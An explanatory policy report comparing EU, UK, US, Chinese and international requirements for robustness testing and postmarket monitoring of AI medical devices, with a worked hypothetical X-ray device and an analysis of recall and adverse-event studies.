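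The Omnibus also gave the Commission a way to reduce the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt rules that specify where makers of regulated products can skip parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, because the law on their product already gives equivalent protection. Such an exemption would be hard to justify for attacks on AI models. The Omnibus recitals describe the AI Act as adding protection against poor robustness and third-party attacks to existing product laws without duplicating them, and MDCG has said that device law doesn't explicitly cover AI-specific risks. Parts of the AI Act's risk management and documentation rules overlap much more with device law.

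### A revision that could remove the duties

Device makers wanted a larger exemption. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, MedTech Europe and other industry associations lobbied for device law to be the single route to compliance. Parliament supported them, but the Council, which represents the member states, did not. MedTech Europe acknowledges that the Council's position prevailed and calls the revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for addressing its remaining concerns.

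The European Commission had already proposed that revision on 16 December 2025, in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*. The revision would move the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, they apply only if the Commission adopts a further act to introduce them, as explained in Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when adopting such acts.

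When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it also obliged the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so that no gap would open. A duty to take requirements into account is weaker, because the Commission could consider a requirement and leave it out.

The proposal could also narrow the AI Act's reach indirectly. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the proposal would move some software into lower risk classes, where makers no longer need a notified body. Needing a notified body is one of the two conditions for being high-risk under the Act. These products could therefore fall outside Article 15 even if the device regulations stayed in Section A.

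RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that earn money from such checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before the revision becomes law, so makers don't yet know whether Article 15 will ever apply to them directly.

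### Robustness without a definition

Even if Article 15 survives, makers may struggle to work out how to comply. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the AI Act does not specify clearly enough what robustness means or how to assess it. They start from the usual idea that a robust model keeps performing well when its input changes slightly. To test that, a maker has to decide which inputs to use, which changes to make, how to measure performance and how large a fall to tolerate, and the Act doesn't settle any of these.

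Tamponi and colleagues reduce the problem to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that should stay stable. Suppose images from a new scanner lower every patient's score from the X-ray device by 0.2. The device would still rank patients in the same order, so its AUROC at a hospital with only that scanner would stay at 0.95. But with the cut-off fixed at 0.5, a patient who would have scored 0.6 would now score 0.4 and not be flagged, so the device would be dangerous despite its stable AUROC.

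"Robustness to what" means the changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues argue that these depend on the use case, the data and the type of model, and illustrate this with two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microscope slides of stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
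| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Held-out Shenzhen images and a US collection |
| What changed | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | The patient population |
| Measures | AUROC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | AUROC before and after |

The kidney study also tested training on manipulated images as a defence, along with a variant that uses separate internal settings for clean and manipulated images. The tuberculosis study included no attacks. The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, and a good result on one would reveal almost nothing about the other.

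The comparison supports the claim that a single generic test is not enough, but it is less convincing as evidence that context determines which test is right. Tamponi and colleagues describe manipulation as a plausible risk in digital pathology and population differences as the expected problem for the chest X-ray model. However, someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray, and pathology laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue. The two research teams asked different questions, and a regulator could reasonably want both answered for either product.

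The tuberculosis test changed what counted as a correct answer as well as the population. The Shenzhen data contained confirmed cases, whereas the US images showed features associated with tuberculosis, alongside other lung abnormalities. A fall in AUROC might partly reflect this difference.

If each maker decides which changes matter for its product, it can choose the ones its product handles well. Tamponi and colleagues want to limit that freedom with layered standards. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and standards for particular fields would list the relevant changes and suitable tests. A public repository, which makers could help update, would keep the methods current.

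### Unfinished European standards

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but a maker that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Commission reported that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed the requested date of August 2025 and were still working on the standards. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, also cited the delay.

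Existing guidance on robustness is general. The standards bodies have adopted an international technical report on neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No device could meet that description literally. The report surveys statistical, mathematical and experimental ways to assess a network, but it doesn't specify which of them the maker of an X-ray device should use. A planned third part of the series should cover attacks and distribution shift, but in late 2025 Tamponi and colleagues doubted that it would be specific enough for different medical uses.

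### Trials and a commission in the United Kingdom

British law requires less AI-specific evidence than EU law will. The UK still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and let makers certify much medical software themselves as class I. Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked devices for now, so European requirements affect what British patients receive. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required makers to actively monitor their devices after release, but they don't specify accuracy checks for AI.

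The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been using trials to work out what else to ask for. In its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox launched in 2024, makers and officials examine real products together under supervision. The pilot ran until spring 2025. Participants included Philips, whose software drafts the summary of a radiology report, a task in which a model can invent findings, and Newton's Tree, whose platform monitors AI tools in hospitals. The MHRA used the pilot to study invented findings, the explanations that clinicians need, and monitoring after release. It then began a second round with other products. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale, and the pilot did not produce binding tests or pass marks.

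In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. British and US officials were still working on how to regulate generative AI in October 2026, when they discussed their efforts at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

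### International principles and China's guideline

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA and the MHRA, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a list that the US, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Under the principles, makers should keep training and test data separate, use data that represent the intended patients, test devices under clinically relevant conditions, assess how clinicians and software perform together, and monitor models in use. The principles also include good security practice but don't name any adversarial test. Each principle is a short statement, and none is binding. Their main value is that regulators in different countries can base more detailed rules on the same ideas.

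China has gone further on distribution shift. A 2022 review guideline for AI medical devices from its regulator's device evaluation centre lists robustness, repeatability and reproducibility among the properties to assess. Under it, makers should also analyse which factors affect the algorithm's performance and by how much, such as the imaging equipment, the image settings, the mix of diseases and the features of the lesions. The maker of the X-ray device, for instance, would have to estimate how much sensitivity falls on portable machines; reporting that the test set included some wouldn't be enough. The guideline is only guidance, however, and the maker and the reviewer decide how large a fall is acceptable.

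### How the requirements compare

| Regulator or text | Legal force | Attacks | Distribution shift | Unforeseen failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, current law | Binding | Security processes and a vulnerability plan for internet-capable devices | Subgroup results under some special controls | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| FDA, 2025 draft | Not binding, not final | Threat model, fuzz and penetration testing; no named evasion test | External test sites, subgroup results, foreseeable changes in input | Monitoring plan, usually optional for a 510(k) |
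| EU, MDR | Binding | General IT security | Clinical evidence for the intended patients and setting | Postmarket surveillance, clinical follow-up and regular safety reports |
| EU, AI Act | Binding on devices from August 2028, unless the revision changes this | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and other named attacks, where appropriate | Representative data; consistent performance throughout the system's life | Event logs and postmarket monitoring |
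| UK, MHRA | Binding device rules; Airlock trials are advisory | No AI-specific test | No AI-specific test | Active postmarket surveillance |
| International forum, 2025 principles | Not binding | Good security practice | Representative data and clinically relevant test conditions | Monitoring of models in use |
| China, 2022 guideline | Not binding | Robustness assessment, with separate guidance on cybersecurity | Analysis of how equipment, settings and disease mix affect performance | Adverse-event reporting under general device rules |

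## Four views on what should be required

None of these regulators sets a pass mark for altered images or unfamiliar scanners. People who want to fill that gap disagree about which evidence is worth having and who should produce it. Some want less evidence before release and more monitoring afterwards. Others want clinical studies at independent sites, mandatory attack and stress tests, or checks by every hospital that uses a device. A regulator could combine these demands, and several organisations support parts of more than one.

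Much of the recent argument is about the discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA published on 18 August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions, on subjects from risk assessment to monitoring. Comments were due by 19 October, and *GenAI*, a RAPS news report, reports more than 500. The comments concern generative devices, so they don't directly cover products like the hypothetical X-ray device, but most of the arguments apply to both.

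### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

Some people argue that regulators should focus less on perfecting premarket studies and more on monitoring devices in use. A premarket study measures one version of a model, at a few hospitals, over a limited period. Afterward, hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients changes, and errors turn up that nobody had thought to test for.

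The boldest request is to exempt certain medical AI software from 510(k) review. The consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA for this in October 2025 on behalf of the imaging company Harrison.ai, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025). The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) proposes a milder exchange. The association, which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organisations, asked the FDA to explore a route in which makers could cover more uses of a product with fewer 510(k) applications if they submitted detailed monitoring plans and accepted extra special controls. The association says that makers now generally need several applications to extend one technology to more conditions, and that they often pass the fees on to hospitals through higher prices.

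The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Companies in its TEMPO pilot for digital health products can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reported. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

If the FDA adopted this approach for the X-ray device, the main addition to the 510(k) would be a binding monitoring plan. The hospital association wants makers to face standards that cover performance metrics, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and what they must tell users about continuing performance. The FDA's discussion paper suggests rerunning benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and tracking any decline.

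Authorisation would take no longer, but the costs would continue for as long as the device was in use. Much of the expense comes from finding out which patients were really ill. In the maker's test, 10 of the 820 images that the X-ray device left unflagged showed a collapsed lung. If radiologists rechecked 100 unflagged images at random, they would expect to find about one miss, so a reliable estimate of sensitivity would take more than a thousand rechecks. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues more broadly that the FDA's rules for the whole life of a product raise barriers to entry and concentrate the market.

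Critics object that patients bear the risk while data are being collected. Supporters reply that delay harms patients too. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, makes this argument about clinical decision support software in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*. It argues that hospitals may hold back from using the software widely if they can't predict which ordinary features will make it a regulated device.

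Supporters can also limit the exchange to low-risk products. In its discussion paper, the FDA places devices on a grid according to what they do, from offering information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that the evidence expected would depend on a device's position on the grid. A regulator could therefore accept more uncertainty about a tool that summarises a leaflet than about one that adjusts a drug dose.

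A harder problem is that the monitoring might not happen. The FDA suggested this exchange in guidance on PMA and De Novo decisions, but Lenz writes that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that some of the postmarket controls may require new legal powers.

The main device lobbies also oppose a general duty to monitor. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI performance in the real world, AdvaMed, a trade association, warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring. This is unconvincing as a general rule because a locked model can still lose accuracy when patients or scanners change. If makers won lighter premarket review and also defeated monitoring duties, patients would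 get less evidence both before and after devices reach the market.

### Clinical studies at independent sites

Lee and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from early failures. Their team includes Joseph Ross of Yale and Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA. They found that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. They suggest that requiring prospective evaluation, or issuing clearances that lapse if the maker doesn't supply confirming data, "may reduce these risks."

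A prospective study can reveal problems that a test on stored images would miss. The maker has to test the system on patients as they arrive, including those with blurred images or unusual anatomy, and can't quietly drop the difficult cases afterwards. If clinicians see the output, the study can also show whether they act on it. Lee and colleagues don't specify where such studies should take place, but using independent sites would also make them a form of external validation.

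Others want more evidence from real care without endorsing this exact rule. In October 2025, a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA called for ways to measure effectiveness in real-world use as well as technical performance, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. It also called for a national data network similar to Sentinel, which the FDA uses to monitor the safety of medical products. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that brings together health systems and technology companies. He said the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work, Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

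If regulators required prospective studies, makers would also have to submit a study protocol, results from consecutive patients and probably separate figures for each site. Only about one in ten FDA summaries describes a prospective study, so this would be new work for most makers. Small companies without partner hospitals would probably wait longest to deploy their products.

How long a study takes depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, finding the 140 or so cases needed to estimate sensitivity fairly precisely takes about 14,000 X-rays. A hospital group taking 200,000 X-rays a year would produce that many in less than a month, but it would need seven years to find enough cases of a condition that affects 1 patient in 10,000. Requiring the same precision for every condition would therefore barely delay some products and make others impossible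 to sell.

Lee and colleagues don't discuss costs or delays, but their lapsing clearance would ease both, because the maker could sell the device while collecting the data. Shadow deployment is a cheaper kind of prospective study, in which the software analyses patients as they arrive but clinicians don't see its output, so its mistakes can't affect care. This would measure accuracy but not how clinicians respond to the device.

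A lapsing clearance resembles a monitoring plan, except that the device leaves the market automatically if the maker doesn't deliver the data. Under an ordinary monitoring plan, the FDA would have to act to remove it. A lapsing clearance therefore gives the maker a much stronger reason to finish the study, but a hospital could lose a tool it relies on. Since 510(k) clearances don't currently expire, Congress would probably have to change the law.

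### Attack and stress tests as engineering evidence

Security researchers want regulators to treat AI models much like electrical medical equipment. Engineers test that equipment's insulation at voltages well above those of normal use, rather than running a clinical trial to find out whether it gives patients shocks. Farhad Abtahi and colleagues, for example, recommended making adversarial testing mandatory in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), an analysis of how attackers could corrupt medical AI.

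Supporters of mandatory tests want them partly because a maker that voluntarily tests its own product against attacks and publishes the results may look worse than a competitor that did no such testing. If every maker of a device type had to run the same test, hospitals could compare the results.

A submission for the X-ray device would add the result of an evasion test. Suppose testers may alter each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. If the device flagged 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs before the attack and 54 afterwards, its sensitivity under that attack is 54%. The maker would then repeat the test with ordinary changes, such as added noise, a slight rotation or a lower X-ray dose.

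These tests are cheap compared with clinical studies, because a maker can reuse images whose correct answers it already knows. The main costs are computing time and specialists. Testing might cause a short delay for a company that built its own model and a longer one for a company whose product relies on another company's model, which it can't inspect. For generative devices, the FDA has proposed confidential files in which developers of underlying models could give it information directly, according to MedTech Dive. But submission would be voluntary, and a description of a model can't replace testing it with attacks.

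Sceptics can point out that hospitals have more pressing worries than deliberate changes to an image's pixels. One answer is that a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. Another is that stress tests are useful even without an attacker, since a device that fails on slightly noisy images may also fail on images from an old scanner. This second answer supports testing with ordinary noise and rotation, but it doesn't establish that makers should also defend against carefully chosen pixel changes.

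Makers can train a model to pass a fixed test without making it more robust to anything else. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues propose field-specific standards and a regularly updated repository of methods, which would reduce this problem. Industry may accept this approach more readily than tests written by the FDA alone. AdvaMed prefers international consensus standards, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, asked the agency to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies.

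### Assurance in the hospital that uses the device

Even if a maker tests its device at many hospitals, most of the hospitals that buy it will not be among them. The simplest way to find out whether the device works at a particular hospital is to test it on that hospital's patients and scanners. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, called this kind of local validation "nonnegotiable" and cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool in widely used patient-record software, as proof that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

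The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, supports this approach. In guidance written with CHAI, it recommends that hospitals validate models on local data and workflows before using them and monitor them continuously afterward, according to OR Manager (2025). Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told an FDA advisory committee that local governance probably matters more than national "because value sets are often local", RAPS reported. For instance, one hospital might accept more false alarms from the X-ray device to avoid missing a collapsed lung, while another with few radiologists might not.

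Local validation would add little to a maker's submission, though regulators could require makers to supply a test protocol and the software to run it. Hospitals would bear the cost, and small ones would face the longest delays. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). Among hospitals that used AI, 61% had checked its accuracy locally, but only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. These figures suggest many hospitals can do some local testing, but they don't show how good the tests were.

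Hospital groups are among the strongest critics of making this the main safeguard. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell, partly because many AI models are too opaque for hospitals to find their flaws. It added that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for ongoing measurement.

But a small hospital can check a device without repeating the maker's whole study. Suppose it takes 20 chest X-rays a day and 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung. It would need almost two years to see 140 cases, but only about seven weeks to see ten. A device with 90% sensitivity would find five or fewer of those ten in about one of every 600 such checks, so a result that bad would be a strong warning. A check of this size can detect a large drop in sensitivity, but not a fall from 90% to 80%. It also depends on a radiologist finding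 the collapsed lungs that the device missed.

Hospitals can also share the work. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), written on behalf of six academic health centres, asked the US health department for supervised settings like those the MHRA runs in Britain. Hughes reported that several states are setting up their own.

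### Gottlieb's framework for academic medical centres

Some hospitals build their own models. Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that most academic centres believe FDA oversight doesn't reach these models because the centres don't market them across state lines. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warns that internally developed models, generative assistants and decision support that doesn't count as a device often fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. Stricter 510(k) requirements would not help patients exposed to tools outside that jurisdiction.

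Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed in JAMA Health Forum in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued against regulating them as commercial devices and against leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

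In February 2025 Gottlieb criticised FDA oversight in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, published by AEI, the think tank where he works. He warned that treating software with advanced analytical abilities as a medical device could keep it out of electronic patient records. He had ties to the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and sat on the boards of Illumina and Tempus AI, according to Healthcare Dive. But if most centres now assume that no device rules apply to their own models, his 2026 proposal could increase oversight of those models.

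Weissman and his co-authors want to adapt the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory testing, for AI. Oversight under CLIA depends on how complex a test is and how much harm a wrong result could do. Laboratories that go beyond the simplest, lowest-risk tests must verify that a new commercial test performs properly on site before they report patients' results. For many of these tests, they must also regularly analyse samples whose correct results they don't know. An outside examiner could similarly send images to a hospital with its own X-ray model and mark its results, so the hospital could not pass simply by declaring that the model works.

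A separate framework could also encourage developers to choose the lighter set of rules. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that researchers and AI companies can already face more scrutiny than vendors of patient-record software for models that do the same job. Gottlieb's framework would add to this problem unless it required similar evidence for similar risks, whoever built the model. Europe's in-house exemption has the same weakness.

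### What groups told the FDA

The 2026 comments are hard to sort into support for regulation and opposition to it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's risk grid as a guide to how much evidence a maker needs, but opposes using it as "a de facto new classification system". It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two makers could classify similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design products around those boundaries instead of the actual risk.

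Despite its general warnings about regulation, the Chamber wants makers to evaluate specific clinical tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, and what remains uncertain. A careful robustness report would contain much the same information. The Chamber is wary of claims of general "competency". That term comes from the FDA's idea of assessing generative devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence.

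The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. In October it published a framework for AI agents, which can take actions as well as give advice. Under the framework, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). A regulator could apply that principle by requiring a study before release, or by limiting a device to supervised work at first and widening its role as results come in.

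Other provider groups focused on who should be responsible. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), these groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices and argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals and surgeons made much the same argument about monitoring in the 2025 consultation.

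Medical and industry groups disagreed about the FDA's powers after an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. AdvaMed said the agency could regulate generative products with its existing tools, while the American College of Radiology said the agency's pathways needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

Patients raised harms that the usual accuracy figures don't measure. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA in 2025 that people experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed, MedTech Dive reported. A false alarm from the X-ray device might lead to an unnecessary CT scan and never appear in an injury report.

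Many of these groups recommend evidence that someone else would have to collect. Device lobbies resist general monitoring duties, while hospitals and surgeons want vendors to do the monitoring. Their self-interest is a reason to discount their claims about who is best placed to monitor, but not their practical knowledge. Hospitals cannot inspect the inner workings of commercial models, and vendors often cannot see patients' later diagnoses. Monitoring may therefore fail unless regulators give duties to both.

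### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for earlier access. Much of it depends on five factual questions:

1. **What do failure records show?** If devices without clinical validation fail more often because nobody tested them properly, requiring studies could prevent harm. If the link has another cause, or the records miss most failures, the case for studies needs other evidence.
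2. **How much does performance fall in new settings?** Small, predictable falls would make a few external sites sufficient. Large differences between hospitals would favour local validation.
3. **How realistic are attacks?** The answer depends on who can reach a device's inputs or training data, what they would gain, and whether easier crimes would serve them just as well.
4. **Do tests predict performance in use?** A stress test or benchmark deserves a place in a submission only if devices that do well on it also tend to do well with patients.
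5. **Does monitoring detect failure in time?** Accepting less evidence before release is defensible only if someone notices a failing device, and can stop its use, before it harms many people.

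## What recalls and adverse-event reports reveal

Lee and colleagues based their case for clinical studies on recalls, one of the two main public records of device failure in the United States. The other is MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports on malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. It is better suited to reporting a broken part than a model that has become less accurate.

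### How a failure enters the record

In a recall, a maker corrects or removes a product that violates FDA law. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves. A software update can count as a recall, and hospitals may keep using the recalled device.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, according to *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a review of the records by the consultancy Hardian Health. Class I recalls involve a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a slight chance of serious harm, and class III covers faults unlikely to hurt anyone. Device classes are numbered in the opposite order, with class I as the lowest risk.

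The law requires makers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events to MAUDE. A maker must report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days, or five if it must act urgently to protect the public. User error and poor labelling count as possible causes, so a maker can't skip a report just because the software ran as designed. Individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

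Suppose the hypothetical X-ray device misses a collapsed lung and the patient gets worse. Before anyone files a report, a clinician has to find the collapsed lung, notice that the software missed it, and tell the hospital or the maker. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a review of such reports, lists several reasons why harm goes unreported. Staff may not connect the harm with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work in a place where people rarely report anything.

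### Three counts of recalls

Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar count in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, as did Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

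| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 | 691 |
| Recall records up to | November 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Recall events | 182 | Not counted | 113 |

The totals of 182 and 43 differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a device with five recalls added five events, and one recall that covered three devices added three. Ren and colleagues looked only at whether and when each device had a recall.

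The gap between 60 devices and 43 is harder to explain. Ren and colleagues stopped three months earlier and used a device list from previous research. Three months seems too short for 17 more devices to be recalled for the first time, so the teams probably also differed in which products they included and how they matched those products to recall entries.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The comparison concerns the timing of recalls, so it doesn't mean that AI-enabled devices have twice as many. Part of the difference may reflect how new these products are, since a device cleared in 2023 couldn't have had a late recall before the study ended. The early risk looks smaller when measured by device, with about 3.4% of devices having a recall in their first year and 8.2% within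 five years.

Makers took a long time to finish many of the corrections. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

The largest category, with 109 events, was diagnostic or measurement errors, which probably covers more than cases of a model getting the answer wrong. Lin and colleagues, who attributed 75% of their 113 recalls to software, give an example of the problem for each of their 40 devices. The examples include short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. The software faults include images that could appear flipped and a program that might bring up another patient's scan for comparison. The software's low sensitivity is the problem in only one of the 40 examples.

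These records can show regulators which failures to test for. For example, a flipped X-ray could lead the hypothetical device to mark the wrong lung. Once one maker has recalled a product over flipped images, reviewers can ask every maker of imaging software to test for the problem, which costs little and doesn't require a clinical study.

### Whether missing studies cause recalls

In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, this would mean that about 8% of those without it were.

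Ren and colleagues' raw figures look much the same.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.2 for devices without a study. The two teams analysed largely the same devices and many of the same recalls, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

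Tinglong Dai, who led the first study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. That alone proves little, since the same was true of the vast majority of devices that weren't recalled. Comparing recall rates between devices with and without studies is more useful, though other differences between the two groups could affect the result.

Products with and without published clinical studies may differ in whether they include hardware. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 29 of 239 products that combine software with a physical device (12.1%), compared with 14 of 664 stand-alone programs (2.1%). A scanner's motors, cables and batteries can fail however good its algorithm is. If makers of such products also publish fewer clinical studies, which is plausible for equipment cleared mainly on engineering tests, the lack of a study will appear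 riskier than it is. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware.

Ren and colleagues did adjust for it. Their model estimates hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for combined products was 4.45, with a 95% credible interval of 1.92 to 10.66, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The ratio for missing study information was only 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues still list missing study information as a risk factor because they accepted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk, which leaves up to a 20% chance that the factor lowers it.

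In addition, the 1.39 is for devices whose study information was missing, which isn't the same as having no study. For a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no reported problems, the model predicted a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if the product had a clinical study and 4.9% if it was known to have none. The intervals are wide, at 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%. Even if the whole difference were causal, makers would have to run about 80 extra studies to avoid one recall in the first year.

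The model may understate the value of studies, however. It had more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalled devices, so to avoid chance findings the team used a method that pulls weak effects towards zero. The team also adjusted for problems reported after release, such as misuse. If a device without a study confuses its users and the confusion leads to a recall, adjusting for that confusion removes part of the effect the model was meant to estimate.

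Recalls also varied with the type of company. Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their odds ratio of 5.9 is about twice the one for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a recall can also be a sign of a careful maker. Large companies may have more units in use and more staff looking for faults, which would help them find and correct problems that a small company would never hear about.

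Both teams used public information to decide whether a device had been studied, so some devices they classed as unstudied may have had good unpublished studies.

A regulator could reasonably treat a missing study as a warning sign and use it to decide which devices to watch most closely. The recall data don't establish how many failures a mandatory study would prevent. Its value would depend on the type of failure. A study with real patients could have revealed low sensitivity, but it would be an expensive way to find a weak probe handle.

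Usage problems are a better argument for studying devices in real care. Of 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had a recall. The hazard ratio was 3.33, with an interval (0.97 to 10.71) that just includes no effect. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones. They call this a safety challenge unique to AI, but their study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that the challenge is unique. Makers also have an interest in describing a fault as misuse. Still, a reader study or a trial could reveal many of these problems before release.

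### What is in the reports

MAUDE contains many more entries than the recall database, but they cover few AI-enabled devices. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, including 30 of injury and one of death, for 36 of the 691 devices they studied.

Babic and colleagues studied 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and linked them to 943 adverse-event reports. Two products account for 594 of these: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples, and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone. The team says that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The reports are highly concentrated by either measure, but the 98% figure doesn't fit the team's own breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%.

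Many reports about one product don't necessarily mean it is dangerous. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, reported small issues more than 90 times. Hardian Health praises this company and the heart-imaging company HeartFlow for reviewing their own products and reporting what they find. A product with few reports can also have a serious fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a system that lets staff monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

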